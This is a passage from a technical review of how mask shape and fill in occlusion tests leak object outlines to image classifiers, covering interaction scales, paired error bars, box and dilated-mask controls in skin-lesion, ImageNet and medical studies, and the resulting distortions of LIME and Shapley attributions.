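*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes this problem in memory research, using an invented experiment in which recall dropped more over time in one condition than in another. Whether this means forgetting was faster in that condition depends on how the chance of recall relates to the quality of the stored information. Loftus tried four possible relations. Forgetting was faster in that condition under two of them, equally fast in both conditions under a third, and slower under the fourth.

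Statisticians call a difference between differences an interaction. An interaction is removable if some change of scale makes it disappear. If the order of two conditions reverses, the interaction is a crossover, and no change of scale that preserves order can remove it. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified only four of 66 significant interactions published in a journal on ageing in 2008 as non-removable.

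The central example does cross over. Layer masking is behind with object masks (0.20 against 0.30) and ahead with broken ones (0.70 against 0.60). Let g be any scale on which higher accuracy gets a higher value. The difference between gaps is then

[g(0.70) − g(0.60)] + [g(0.30) − g(0.20)].

Both brackets are positive for any g, so layer masking has the larger gap on every such scale. The published averages for the ordinary ResNet-50 cross over in the same way, so the choice of scale can't explain them. An unequal fill cost still could, because the example with c_obj = −0.10 and s = 0 has exactly these accuracies.

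The same answers follow from a rule in *Buy three but get only two*, which says that the smallest of the three effects in a design with two factors at two levels each is always uninterpretable. Here the three effects are the overall difference between methods, the overall difference between placements, and the interaction between method and placement. In the example with two gaps of 0.40, the interaction is the smallest. In the central example, the smallest is the overall difference between methods, which is zero.

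Even when the direction of a result is safe, its size depends on the scale. In the central example, grey paint lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.60 with broken masks. An "equal" cost with object masks could mean the same number of points, the same factor on the odds, or the same proportion of correct predictions:

| Meaning of "equal cost" | Grey paint without help from the outline | s |
|---|---|---|
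| Same number of points | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Same factor on the odds | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Same proportion of correct predictions | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The accuracy losses from the fill can be equal on every scale only if the fill causes no loss or moving the mask makes no difference to accuracy. Roth and Sant'Anna prove a similar result for parallel trends. The assumption holds on every scale essentially only if the groups are as good as randomly assigned, if nothing would have changed over time without the treatment, or if the population is a mixture of these two cases. They also note that rescaling doesn't affect whether the assumption holds for a yes-or-no outcome, but this applies to relabelling individual outcomes, while log-odds rescale the average.

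Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, recommend choosing a scale that people can interpret, even if another would make the interaction disappear. In one example, current smokers had 21.7 times the lung cancer risk of people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, people exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk, and people exposed to both had 43.1 times. That is much closer to the 30.9 expected if the risks added than to the 221 expected if they multiplied. The additive scale was the useful one because the aim was to decide whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking, and that depends on the number of extra cancers.

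The choice of scale for masks likewise depends on the purpose. Accuracy is the natural scale for estimating how many predictions a leaking outline changes. To support a claim about how strongly the classifier responds to outlines, the result should also hold on other scales.

### How precise the estimates are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for tests of language models, and they apply equally to image classifiers. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an accuracy p measured on n photographs, is

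√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 50 photographs in a class, the standard error of an accuracy p is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. A difference between two gaps combines four accuracies. If they were independent, their squared standard errors would add, and the difference would have a standard error of up to 14 points. For the accuracies in the central example, it would be 13 points, so the 95% confidence interval around the difference of 0.20 would run from about −0.05 to 0.45.

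The four accuracies are not independent because they come from the same photographs. The classifier tends to label easy photographs correctly in all four conditions and hard ones incorrectly in all four. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general because they make a test more precise without requiring more data.

To use the pairing, give each photograph 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one in each condition, and compute

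d = (layer broken − layer object) − (grey broken − grey object).

The average of d is the difference between gaps. Fifty photographs could produce the central example like this:

| Photographs | Layer, object | Layer, broken | Grey, object | Grey, broken | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

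Ten photographs have d = 1 and the rest have d = 0, so the average is 0.20. The standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √50, which is about 6 points, less than half the figure for independent accuracies. The interval now runs from about 0.09 to 0.31 and excludes zero. Real results would be less orderly, and the gain from pairing would usually be smaller.

Paired resampling, a form of the bootstrap, reaches a similar interval by simulation:

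1. Draw 50 photographs at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and keep each photograph's four results together.
2. Compute the four accuracies and the difference between gaps for this draw.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling the photographs separately for each condition would destroy the pairing and widen the interval again. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many items, and the formula is enough for the average of d. Resampling is more useful for a difference in log-odds, which is not an average over photographs.

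The uncertainty of an average over many classes is harder to estimate, because a classifier tends to get photographs of the same class right or wrong together. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. To generalise beyond the classes tested, a researcher should resample whole classes rather than individual photographs.

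Picking out the most extreme classes also tends to select classes that are extreme by chance. With 1,000 classes, a standard error of 6 points and no real effect, the largest difference between gaps would still be about 19 points. Choosing the classes on half of the photographs and measuring them on the other half corrects for this.

Using more photographs reduces only the sampling error. With 50,000 instead of 50, the standard error in the example would be about 0.2 points, but s values of 0, 0.10 and 0.20 would still fit equally well. Wei and colleagues make the same distinction for their bounds, whose width reflects missing information about fixed records, not the number of images. The standard error also leaves out variation between training runs, so the same network trained from a different random start might give a different result.

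### Permitted and unpermitted conclusions

| Result | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| One method's accuracy gap is large | The network does better when the mask moves off the object | The outline has little influence |
| Layer masking has a larger gap than paint | The outline helps more under paint, if fill costs are equal in both placements | The outline has no influence under layer masking |
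| The methods also change rank | The direction of the difference holds on every scale that preserves order | The fill can't explain the difference |
| The gaps differ but the ranks stay the same | Breaking the mask changes accuracy by more points under one method | The classifier responds more strongly to the outline under the other method |
| The average gaps are equal | The net difference in accuracy points is zero | The outline affects no class and no photograph |
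| Both methods score near zero with object masks | The network rarely names the hidden object | The fill costs as much as it does with broken masks |
| One class stands out among hundreds | The class deserves a test on new photographs | The effect is as large as it first appeared |
| Any difference between gaps | It describes these masks on photographs the network gets right | It measures the use of object shape in ordinary images |

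## Using boxes, enlarged masks and borrowed outlines as controls

The broken mask usually brings the object back into view, which makes its results hard to interpret. A researcher can instead change the outline while keeping the object hidden, by covering it with a rectangle, an enlarged version of its own mask or a mask shaped like something else. These masks also hide some of the object's surroundings, however, because only the object's own mask covers all of it and nothing else.

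### Skin lesions behind black boxes

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, wanted to know whether a network could tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones without seeing the lesion. They used 2,594 close-up photographs from the ISIC Archive, a public collection, with a mask tracing each lesion. They resized the photographs to 299 × 299 pixels and hid more in each of three steps:

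1. Black out the lesion along its border, which leaves its silhouette.
2. Cover it with a black box, which hides the shape of the border but still shows roughly how big the lesion is.
3. Enlarge the box to at least 250 × 250 pixels, about 70% of the image, to hide the size too.

The order follows what dermatologists look for, since an irregular border and a large diameter are both signs of melanoma.

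For each step, they trained and tested networks on photographs altered in that way. They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 50%. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) lists the AUCs, along with results for networks trained on ISIC and tested on 872 photographs from another collection, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy.

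| Hidden region | AUC on ISIC | AUC on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Lesion, along its border | 77.3% | 72.3% |
| Box around the lesion | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Box of at least 250 × 250 pixels | 71.1% | 71.5% |

The first drop on ISIC, 9.0 points, is the loss from removing the colour and texture inside the lesion, minus whatever the retrained network recovers from the silhouette.

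The second step replaces the silhouette with a rectangle and also hides a little more skin. Performance drops by only 0.2 points, much less than the variation between runs. The ISIC averages give little support to Bissoto and colleagues' conclusion, in the 2019 paper, that the border is an essential feature for classification.

The third drop, 6.0 points, is harder to attribute to one cause because the large box hides both the lesion's size and most of the remaining skin. There is no third drop on the Atlas, so whatever information the networks lost on ISIC may have been peculiar to that collection.

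The networks scored higher with most of the picture blacked out than the 67% dermatologists averaged on intact photographs in a separate benchmark. Bissoto and colleagues attribute this to biases in the datasets, such as traces of how the photographs were taken.

### What a box still reveals

A box removes the lesion's outline but still shows the lesion's approximate size, proportions and position, and a network trained on boxes can learn to use them. Bissoto and colleagues looked at which photographs each network treated as similar. Lesion size and position mattered much more for the networks trained on boxes than for the network trained on ordinary photographs.

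Another of their experiments comes close to measuring this information directly. To test how much the networks depend on the background, they replaced all the skin around the lesion with the average of the training photographs, which gave every picture the same background. When the lesion is also blacked out, only the mask differs from one picture to the next, so the test also works as a mask-only classifier.

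On ISIC, the AUC was 72.7% with silhouettes, 67.0% with boxes and 59.8% with large boxes. The large boxes should have shown only the lesion's position, but lesions too big for a 250-pixel box kept a bigger one, so the largest lesions could still be distinguished by size.

Replacing the silhouette with a box lowered performance by 5.7 points on the uniform background, compared with 0.2 points on real skin. Real skin probably gives a network other evidence that makes the outline redundant. A small drop from outline to box therefore doesn't show that the outline carried no information, or that the network didn't use it when it was present.

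In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020) followed up with masks that keep the lesion's shape. They used 10,015 photographs from another collection, HAM10000, and an image-processing routine that separates the lesion from the skin by brightness. A VGG-16, an older convolutional network, reached an accuracy of 82.2% on intact photographs and between 80.06% and 81.7% with masks over the lesions. Given only masks, it scored 80.88% on each of four sets.

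They conclude that the models rely on spurious correlations. But the identical scores suggest that the network may have given every image the same answer. If 80.88% of the test images were benign, a network that always answered "benign" would get this score. AUC would have revealed this, because a constant answer scores 50%.

### Objects, black boxes and tiled boxes

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, compared outlines and boxes on everyday photographs. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and made three versions of each test photograph with its object removed. In the first, they blacked out the area inside the object's outline, which they found with GrabCut, an automatic segmentation algorithm. In the second, they blacked out the whole box around the object. In the third, they filled that box with copies of a strip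 of the photograph's background.

They tested ResNet-50s that had trained on different images. Guessing would give 11.1%.

| Training images | Intact | Black outline | Black box | Tiled box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0% | 42.2% | 32.9% | 40.5% |
| About four times as many ordinary photographs | 96.3% | 55.8% | 34.0% | 43.6% |
| Objects pasted onto random backgrounds | 73.2% | 26.7% | 15.3% | 14.6% |

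Xiao and colleagues infer that more training data may help a network use object shape. They write that the network trained on less data did about equally well with outlines and black boxes, while the one trained on more data did about 13% better with outlines. Their table shows larger gaps between outlines and black boxes, at 9.3 and 21.8 points. The gaps between outlines and tiled boxes, at 1.7 and 12.2 points, fit their description better. In both comparisons, the gap is larger for the network trained on more data.

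This gap does not isolate the effect of the outline, because the box also hides more of the background and adds more black. The black and tiled boxes cover the same pixels, yet with more training data the network scored 9.6 points higher with the tiles. So a good part of the 21.8 points may come from the black rectangle disturbing the network. The tiles could also have helped by repeating useful background, such as grass or water.

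The network trained on random backgrounds gives better evidence about the outline. Backgrounds in its training images were unrelated to the class, so training did not reward using them, and with boxes the network did little better than guessing. Hiding some extra background should therefore barely lower its accuracy. Yet it scored 11.4 points higher with a black outline than with a black box, and tiling the box didn't help. Most of the difference probably comes from the outline, or from bits of the object that GrabCut missed. Because this network was trained on cut-out objects, though, it may respond to outlines more strongly than an ordinary one.

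Networks trained and tested on the same kind of altered image scored higher, with 70.9% for black outlines and 54.3% for black boxes.

Boxes leaked some information here too. A network trained only on objects against a black background scored about 23% on photographs with the box around the object hidden. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the box. Scraps of the original background left around the cut-out objects in training may also have helped.

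Fatima and colleagues measured object size and position from ImageNet's bounding boxes and found that both differ between classes across the dataset. Toy shops filled the largest share of the frame on average and balance beams the smallest, while volleyballs were the furthest off centre.

### Fifteen classes with strong surroundings

Moayeri, Singla and Feizi made a similar comparison in *Hard ImageNet*, using 15 ImageNet classes, such as sunglasses, skis and snorkels, for which the surroundings give strong clues. They greyed out the object along its outline, greyed out its box to remove the shape as well, or tiled the box. If a photograph contained several objects of the class, they gave each its own box to keep more of the background visible.

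The networks below had finished training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so none of them could learn from the masks. Swin and ConViT are vision transformers, and the other two are convolutional.

| Network | Intact | Grey outline | Grey box | Tiled box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 80.6% | 61.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| ConViT | 79.9% | 60.1% | 60.0% | 55.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 57.7% | 37.1% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
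| VGG-16 | 71.8% | 46.6% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

Replacing the outline with a box lowered the transformers' scores by about a point or less, and the convolutional networks' scores by five to seven points. The outline may have helped the convolutional networks more, but they may also be more sensitive to a larger grey patch. The averages also don't show the result for sunglasses in particular.

On a comparison set of 20 more ordinary classes, ConViT's accuracy rose from 21.6% with grey outlines to 25.3% with grey boxes. The boxes hid everything the outlines did and more, so either the outline or the nearby background must have been pushing some predictions towards wrong classes.

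How much extra background a box hides depends on the object's shape. A round ball fills 79% of its box. A ski 200 pixels long and 10 wide, lying at 45 degrees, covers 2,000 pixels, but its box covers about 22,000. For the ski, the comparison therefore mostly measures the effect of hiding the surrounding snow.

### Organs behind outlines and boxes

In medical images, the extra area inside a box can contain another organ. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) hid the lungs on chest X-rays, either along their outline or with a box, and trained separate networks on each version. With the lungs hidden by a box, the networks still reached an AUC of 74% for pneumonia and higher AUCs for the other four conditions.

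A radiology resident who looked at X-rays with the lungs hidden found only two of 35 cases. In one, the patient had an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the mask followed the outline of the lungs. A box around both lungs would have covered the heart too, so for this condition, a lower score with a box could simply be due to the hidden heart.

They ran the same comparison on photographs of the retina. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They also tried the reverse, hiding everything except the disc.

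| Visible part of the photograph | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Everything | 68% |
| Everything outside the disc's outline | 58% |
| Everything outside the disc's box | 44% |
| Only the disc, cut out along its outline | 78% |
| Only the disc, cut out as a box | 64% |

The dataset contains only 1,345 photographs, and a score of 44%, which is worse than guessing, suggests that the results are noisy. Even so, the best result surprisingly came from the disc cut out along its outline, which shows less of the eye than the box or the full photograph. An exact outline makes the disc's size easy to measure, but size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

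To test whether the networks used mask size, Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks on only the healthy eyes or only the eyes with glaucoma. For the networks trained with the disc hidden, the AUC rose as the masks on the glaucoma photographs grew, up to a fairly large enlargement. Larger masks hide more of the eye, so the networks must have responded to the size of the mask.

For the networks trained on the disc alone, the AUC reached 100% at the smallest enlargement. This result is weaker evidence about size, because enlarging a cut-out also shows more of the surrounding tissue.

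### Masks of a fixed size

Using the same mask size for every image removes this clue. In *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021) hid a circle centred on the head of the optic nerve. Its radius ranged from 10% to 60% of the image size and didn't depend on the size of the nerve head. Networks trained and tested with the largest circle hidden still detected glaucoma with an AUC of 88%. The circle's size and outline can't explain this result, because they were the same for every eye, but its position could still vary with that of the nerve head.

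Keeping the position constant as well would make the mask identical in every image, so it would carry no information about the class. But the mask would have to cover the object wherever it appeared. Fatima and colleagues found that the object's box takes up about half of an ImageNet picture on average, so a single mask that covered nearly every object would leave little else visible.

Matching the mask's area to the object's hides less of the background, but then the mask can't cover the whole object unless it has the same outline. For example, a tennis ball 100 pixels across has the same area as a square about 89 pixels wide. If the square is centred on the ball, about 9% of the ball sticks out in four slivers. Their curved edges could be enough for a classifier to recognise the ball.

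### Enlarging the object mask

Dilating a mask by r pixels enlarges it by adding every pixel within r pixels of its edge. The object stays hidden and the fill stays the same, but the mask grows and its outline becomes smoother. Dilation works well when the original mask was slightly too small.

It is much less effective at disguising the outline. For a mask with no dents, area A and edge length P, the enlarged area is

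A + Pr + πr².

Suppose the sunglasses are roughly a bar 100 pixels wide and 30 high in a 224 × 224 image. The table shows the effect of enlarging their mask.

| Enlargement | Width and height | Pixels hidden | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 × 30 | 3,000 | 6% |
| 15 | 130 × 60 | about 7,600 | 15% |
| 50 | 200 × 130 | about 23,900 | 48% |

Enlarged by 15 pixels, the mask has probably lost its notch for the nose but is still a wide bar across the eyes. Enlarged by 50 pixels, it is a rounded blob that covers the face too. The mask of an airliner that fills the frame would still show wings after more enlargement, because the gaps between the wings and the body are wide.

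A researcher can enlarge the mask step by step and plot the classifier's score. A sharp fall over the first few pixels of enlargement suggests that the original mask left part of the object uncovered. A slow decline is ambiguous, because the mask loses the object's outline as it covers more of the background. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged masks that hid the lungs, the largest falls for most conditions came only when most of the X-ray was covered.

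Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, enlarged masks by whole tokens. They studied models that answer questions about images in text. They first discarded objects that a model still named after inpainting had removed them, so the surroundings alone should rarely have been enough for a model to name the remaining objects. They then replaced the tokens covering an object with an average token and asked the models to list the objects in each picture.

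These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B, the smallest of the three models:

| Tokens replaced | Share of all tokens | Correctly named objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.1% |
| Object mask shrunk by one token | 3% | 55.3% |
| Object mask | 8% | 19.4% |
| Object mask enlarged by one token | 14% | 11.3% |
| Object mask enlarged by two tokens | 21% | 10.6% |
| Random tokens | 8% | 56.6% |
| Random tokens | 16% | 56.4% |

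Replacing the ring of tokens around the object lowered the score by another 8.2 points. Replacing more tokens at random made almost no difference, so the ring's location matters, not just the number of tokens.

The ring may matter because it covers background right next to the object, because it changes the outline of the replaced region, or because it contains traces of the object. It probably does contain such traces, since the model's image encoder had already mixed information between neighbouring patches by the time Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the tokens. This last explanation seems the most likely, because replacing the second ring removed even more background and smoothed the outline further but lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

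A soft edge can replace a larger mask. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) uses masks with values between 0 and 1, which set how much random noise to add to each pixel, so the altered region fades out gradually. The paper uses noise instead of black fill because the networks had not been trained on images with black regions. However, noise leaves much of the content recognisable, so this method measures sensitivity to a region, not the effect of removing it.

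Varying the mask can also show how much a result depends on its exact shape and position. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) lists five kinds of mask error to test: shrinking the mask, enlarging it, shifting it, leaving out part of it and adding regions that don't belong. If the difference between the results for an object mask and a box disappears after a small shift, it is poor evidence about the outline.

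### Borrowing outlines from other photographs

A borrowed mask is an object mask from a different photograph. For example, a researcher could hide sunglasses with a teapot-shaped mask instead of a sunglasses-shaped one. A borrowed mask is the complete outline of a real object, unlike the pieces of a broken mask.

The simplest version shuffles all the masks in a test set among the photographs. The test set keeps the same outlines, sizes and positions, but the masks no longer carry information about the class, apart from chance matches. But a shuffled mask often misses part of the object, and accuracy rises for the same reason as with the broken mask.

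The borrowed mask can be enlarged until it covers the object, but it then hides more background. To cover sunglasses 100 pixels wide and 30 high, a disc borrowed from a tennis ball has to be at least 104 pixels across. A disc that size hides about 8,600 pixels, nearly three times as many as the sunglasses' own bar-shaped mask.

A better comparison might use two borrowed masks for each photograph, one from the same class and one from a different class. If both hide the same number of pixels and the same share of the object, a difference in accuracy suggests that the kind of outline matters. Even then, in a photograph of sunglasses, the outline of another pair will probably fit the object more closely than the outline of a teapot, so the two masks would leave different parts of the object visible.

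No published studies seem to use borrowed masks in this way. The closest technique is one for brain scans. Researchers usually remove the skull from a scan before analysing it, which leaves the brain's outline exposed. Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, found that a network can use that outline to classify the scans. To prevent this, they warp each scan until all the brains have the same contour, and they report that this removes the effect of brain shape on the classification.

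This works because all brains have roughly the same form. Warping sunglasses and obelisks to a common outline would distort them beyond recognition. If only the hole were warped, it would no longer match the object, and the problem of covering the object would return.

### A proposed crossed experiment

All of these controls change the hidden pixels along with the outline. The following design, which is a proposal and not a published method, would keep the hidden pixels the same. It covers the object with the same box in every condition and draws different shapes inside the box in a second shade:

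1. Choose a box that covers the object and is large enough for every shape in the experiment.
2. Fill the box with light grey.
3. Draw one shape inside it in dark grey: the object's own outline, the outline of an object from another class, or a scrambled outline. Give all three the same area.
4. Run the frozen classifier on each version and record its score for the correct class.

Let K be the box, with 1 at each pixel inside it, and let S be the shape. If d is the dark shade and l the light one, the classifier receives

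(1 − K) ⊙ x + K ⊙ [dS + l(1 − S)].

Only S changes. All three versions have the same visible part of the photograph and the same number of dark and light pixels. The size and position of the box may still hint at the class, but equally in each version. If the arrangement of the shades matters only through the shape they form, the difference in accuracy between the object's own outline and the scrambled one is the difference in how much the two outlines help. It doesn't include the accuracy regained when an object reappears, which dominated the broken-mask test.

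The box has to be large. Suppose the sunglasses cover 2,400 pixels. An obelisk of the same area that is four times as tall as it is wide would be about 98 pixels high. The box would need to be about 110 pixels square to hold both shapes with a small margin, which is five times the area of the sunglasses. It would hide much of the face, so the experiment could measure the outline's effect only with the surroundings that remain visible.

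Scrambling a shape can also add edges that the classifier might react to. Cutting a disc 80 pixels across into quarters and moving them apart adds 320 pixels of straight edge to a circumference of about 251. A random smooth blob with the same area and edge length as the original shape would be a better match, and using several blobs for each photograph would keep one chance resemblance from deciding the result. The shades should also be swapped in half of the trials, since VGG-19 recognised many more black silhouettes on white than white ones on black.

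The design is crossed if each outline also appears in photographs of the other class. Here are invented probabilities for "sunglasses":

| Photograph | Sunglasses outline | Obelisk outline | Scrambled outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face on a beach | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Obelisk in a city square | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Compared with the scrambled outline, the sunglasses outline raises the probability of "sunglasses" by 0.35 on the beach and by 0.18 in the city square, so it favours that label even where nobody would expect a pair. Whether the face strengthens the outline's effect depends on the scale, because in log-odds the rise is larger in the square (2.51) than on the beach (1.73).

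An outline borrowed from another class can also raise that class's probability and so lower the others. On the beach, the obelisk outline gives "sunglasses" a probability of 0.12, less than the scrambled outline's 0.15. This could happen even if the obelisk outline isn't evidence against sunglasses, because probabilities add up to one. If the outline raised "obelisk" from almost nothing to 0.20 and the other classes shrank in proportion, "sunglasses" would fall from 0.15 to 0.12. Comparing the object's own outline with another class's would therefore exaggerate how much the object's own outline helps. The scrambled outline is the safer reference, and using the classifier's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities, avoids this effect.

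The drawings are also unnatural. A dark shape in a light grey rectangle looks like a sign or a screen, and the classifier may respond to that instead of the outline. If accuracy falls close to zero in every condition, it has little room to vary with the outline. Testing a plain box with no shape would show how much the box alone disturbs the classifier.

Even a clear result would apply to drawn silhouettes and not directly to holes in an image. In ordinary occlusion, the black sunglasses sit on a face, with skin and hair right up to their edge. In the proposed experiment they sit on flat grey, where the outline may be easier to detect but there is no face to give it context. The effect could be stronger or weaker than that of a real object mask, so the experiment can test whether a classifier responds to an outline but can't be used to correct its occlusion scores.

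## How mask shape changes attribution scores

If a mask's outline keeps the class probability from falling as far as it otherwise would, the hidden object's occlusion score is too low by that difference, and other parts of the image may score higher than the object.

### When a leak reverses the order

Let D be the fall in probability that a hole would cause if its outline revealed nothing about the removed content, and let L be the probability that the outline adds back. The measured score is D − L. In the invented beach photograph, the sunglasses have D = 0.86 and L = 0.64, so they score 0.22. The patch of beach has D = 0.30 and L = 0, because its outline reveals nothing, so it scores 0.30.

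For two objects, 1 and 2, where object 1 matters more, the scores come out in the wrong order if

L₁ − L₂ > D₁ − D₂.

Here the outline had to add more than 0.86 − 0.30 = 0.56 to give the beach the higher score. When two objects matter about equally, a much smaller leak can reverse their order. If D is 0.40 for one and 0.35 for the other, a leak of 0.06 from the first lowers its score to 0.34 and puts it second. Equal leaks make both scores too low but don't change their order.

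L can also be negative, as with the prairie grouse that the classifier mistook for a black grouse. The classifier's output might then fall from 0.80 to 0.05 instead of to 0.30, and the bird would score 0.75 instead of 0.50.

### How LIME and Shapley values combine many holes

LIME and Shapley methods hide several regions at once, so the outline that matters is that of all the holes together. As *On Thin Ice* (2025) writes it, LIME approximates the classifier's output on a partly hidden image x′ by

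f(x′) ≈ β₀ + Σ βᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The coefficient βᵢ is the region's importance. A Shapley value is the average increase in the output when a region is revealed, taken over every order in which the regions could appear.

Consider a portrait of someone in mirrored sunglasses, with two regions, the sunglasses and the face. These are invented probabilities for "sunglasses" when black paint covers whatever is hidden:

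| Visible regions | If the outline reveals nothing | If the outline reveals sunglasses |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses and face | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Face only | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Sunglasses only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Only the second row changes. When the face is hidden too, the two holes merge into a black oval and the outline of the sunglasses disappears.

Without the leak, revealing the sunglasses adds 0.80 if the face is visible and 0.55 if it isn't, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.675. The face's value is 0.175. With the leak, the sunglasses' value falls to 0.375, the average of 0.20 and 0.55, and the face's value rises to 0.475, the average of 0.30 and 0.65, so the face ranks above the sunglasses.

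Averaging over combinations limits the drop in the sunglasses' value to 0.30, whereas hiding one region at a time would lower their score by 0.60. But the face's value rises by the same 0.30. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with everything visible and the output with everything hidden, here 0.85, so a leak that doesn't change those two outputs can only move credit from one region to another.

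LIME gives the same coefficients in this example if it weights all four images equally. In practice it gives more weight to images with few hidden regions, which would lower the sunglasses' coefficient towards 0.20.

How often an object's outline appears in the masked images depends on how the image is divided into regions. Suppose an object covers eight superpixels, twelve others surround it, and LIME hides each with probability one half. The complete outline appears only when all eight are hidden and all twelve are visible, about once in a million images. If the object is a single region with three neighbours, its outline appears in one image out of 16. Explain Any Concept, a method that *ShapBPT* (2026) describes, is closer to the second example because it computes Shapley values over object-shaped masks from Segment Anything.

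Small regions instead create a crossword-like pattern that can itself change the classifier's output. When half of a picture's squares are painted black, almost every image that LIME uses contains this pattern. If the pattern lowered every output by the same amount, the intercept β₀ would absorb the change. If it pushes nearly every output close to zero, little variation remains for the coefficients to explain, so they mostly reflect noise.

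LIME's linear model also assumes that the effects of regions add up. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this by showing a ResNet-50 each square of an image alone, adding up the resulting feature vectors and comparing the sum with the vector for the whole image. With 16 × 16 squares, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.38 with black paint, 0.44 with grey and 0.65 with layer masking. This test measures additivity rather than missingness bias, and a vision transformer with token dropping scored only 0.09.

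### LIME with paint and with layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi then compared the explanations. They ran LIME on a ResNet-50 for 512 random photographs for which the correct class was among the network's top three predictions. They divided each photograph into about 200 regions in three ways (16 × 16 squares, SLIC and Quickshift) and used 500 randomly masked copies per explanation.

The first measure, top-20 ablation accuracy, is the network's accuracy after the 20 highest-ranked regions are painted grey. Lower accuracy is better, because removing regions that matter should cause errors. The other two measures compare LIME's scores with a segmentation mask of the object. The alignment score is a cosine similarity that averages zero for random scores. Jaccard similarity is the area shared by the object and the top 20 regions, divided by the total area they cover together.

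| Measure | Regions | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation accuracy (lower is better) | Squares | 0.701 | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| | SLIC | 0.740 | 0.574 | 0.406 |
| | Quickshift | 0.570 | 0.348 | 0.229 |
| Alignment (higher is better) | Squares | 0.020 | 0.078 | 0.250 |
| | SLIC | 0.092 | 0.171 | 0.280 |
| | Quickshift | 0.138 | 0.231 | 0.324 |
| Jaccard similarity (higher is better) | Squares | 0.087 | 0.113 | 0.186 |
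| | SLIC | 0.131 | 0.172 | 0.216 |
| | Quickshift | 0.186 | 0.231 | 0.273 |

Layer masking did best on all nine comparisons. When squares were painted black, LIME's alignment score was almost zero, and its Jaccard similarity was about what chance would give for an object that fills 40% of the picture. For an object of that size, twenty random squares would score about 0.09, and twenty squares lying entirely on the object would score about 0.26.

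The ablation test hides the top-ranked regions with grey paint whichever method produced the ranking, so a low accuracy may mean that the regions mattered or that grey paint in those places confused the network. This should favour LIME with grey fill, because the explanation and the test both measure the network's response to the same paint. Layer masking still did better on the ResNet-50, which makes that result more convincing.

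Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested other networks, using 200 photographs, and layer masking did not always do best. For MobileNet-v3 and EfficientNet, whose training included grey areas, grey fill had the better ablation accuracy (0.526 against 0.656 on squares for MobileNet), while layer masking overlapped more with the object. DenseNet also did slightly better with grey fill in the ablation test on SLIC and Quickshift regions, although Balasubramanian and Feizi write that layer masking was best on every measure. The data don't show which measure to trust when they disagree. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports the same difficulty with medical images. The results of its ablation tests changed with the fill, and the paper rejects these tests as a measure of attribution quality in its setting because it has no criterion for choosing a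 fill.

Overlap with the object doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. If a classifier recognises snorkels by the water around them, a faithful explanation highlights the water and gets a low overlap score. Looking sensible doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. In a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tabby cat, LIME with paint gave parts of the cat high positive scores for the dog's class, while layer masking gave a more intuitive picture. People would prefer the layer-masking explanation whether or not the classifier was using the cat.

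These results also provide little evidence about object-shaped masks, because the three segmentations produce small regions that rarely outline a whole object. Layer masking's lead over grey fill was largest on squares, where the scattered pattern is most harmful. The improvement therefore probably comes more from removing that pattern and the fill than from preventing masks from revealing an object's silhouette.

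### Two removal orders that should agree

Leakage can distort the ranking of attribution methods as well as the ranking of objects. Tests of these methods hide pixels in order of importance. If a method is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the test hides the most important pixels first and stay high when it hides the least important first.

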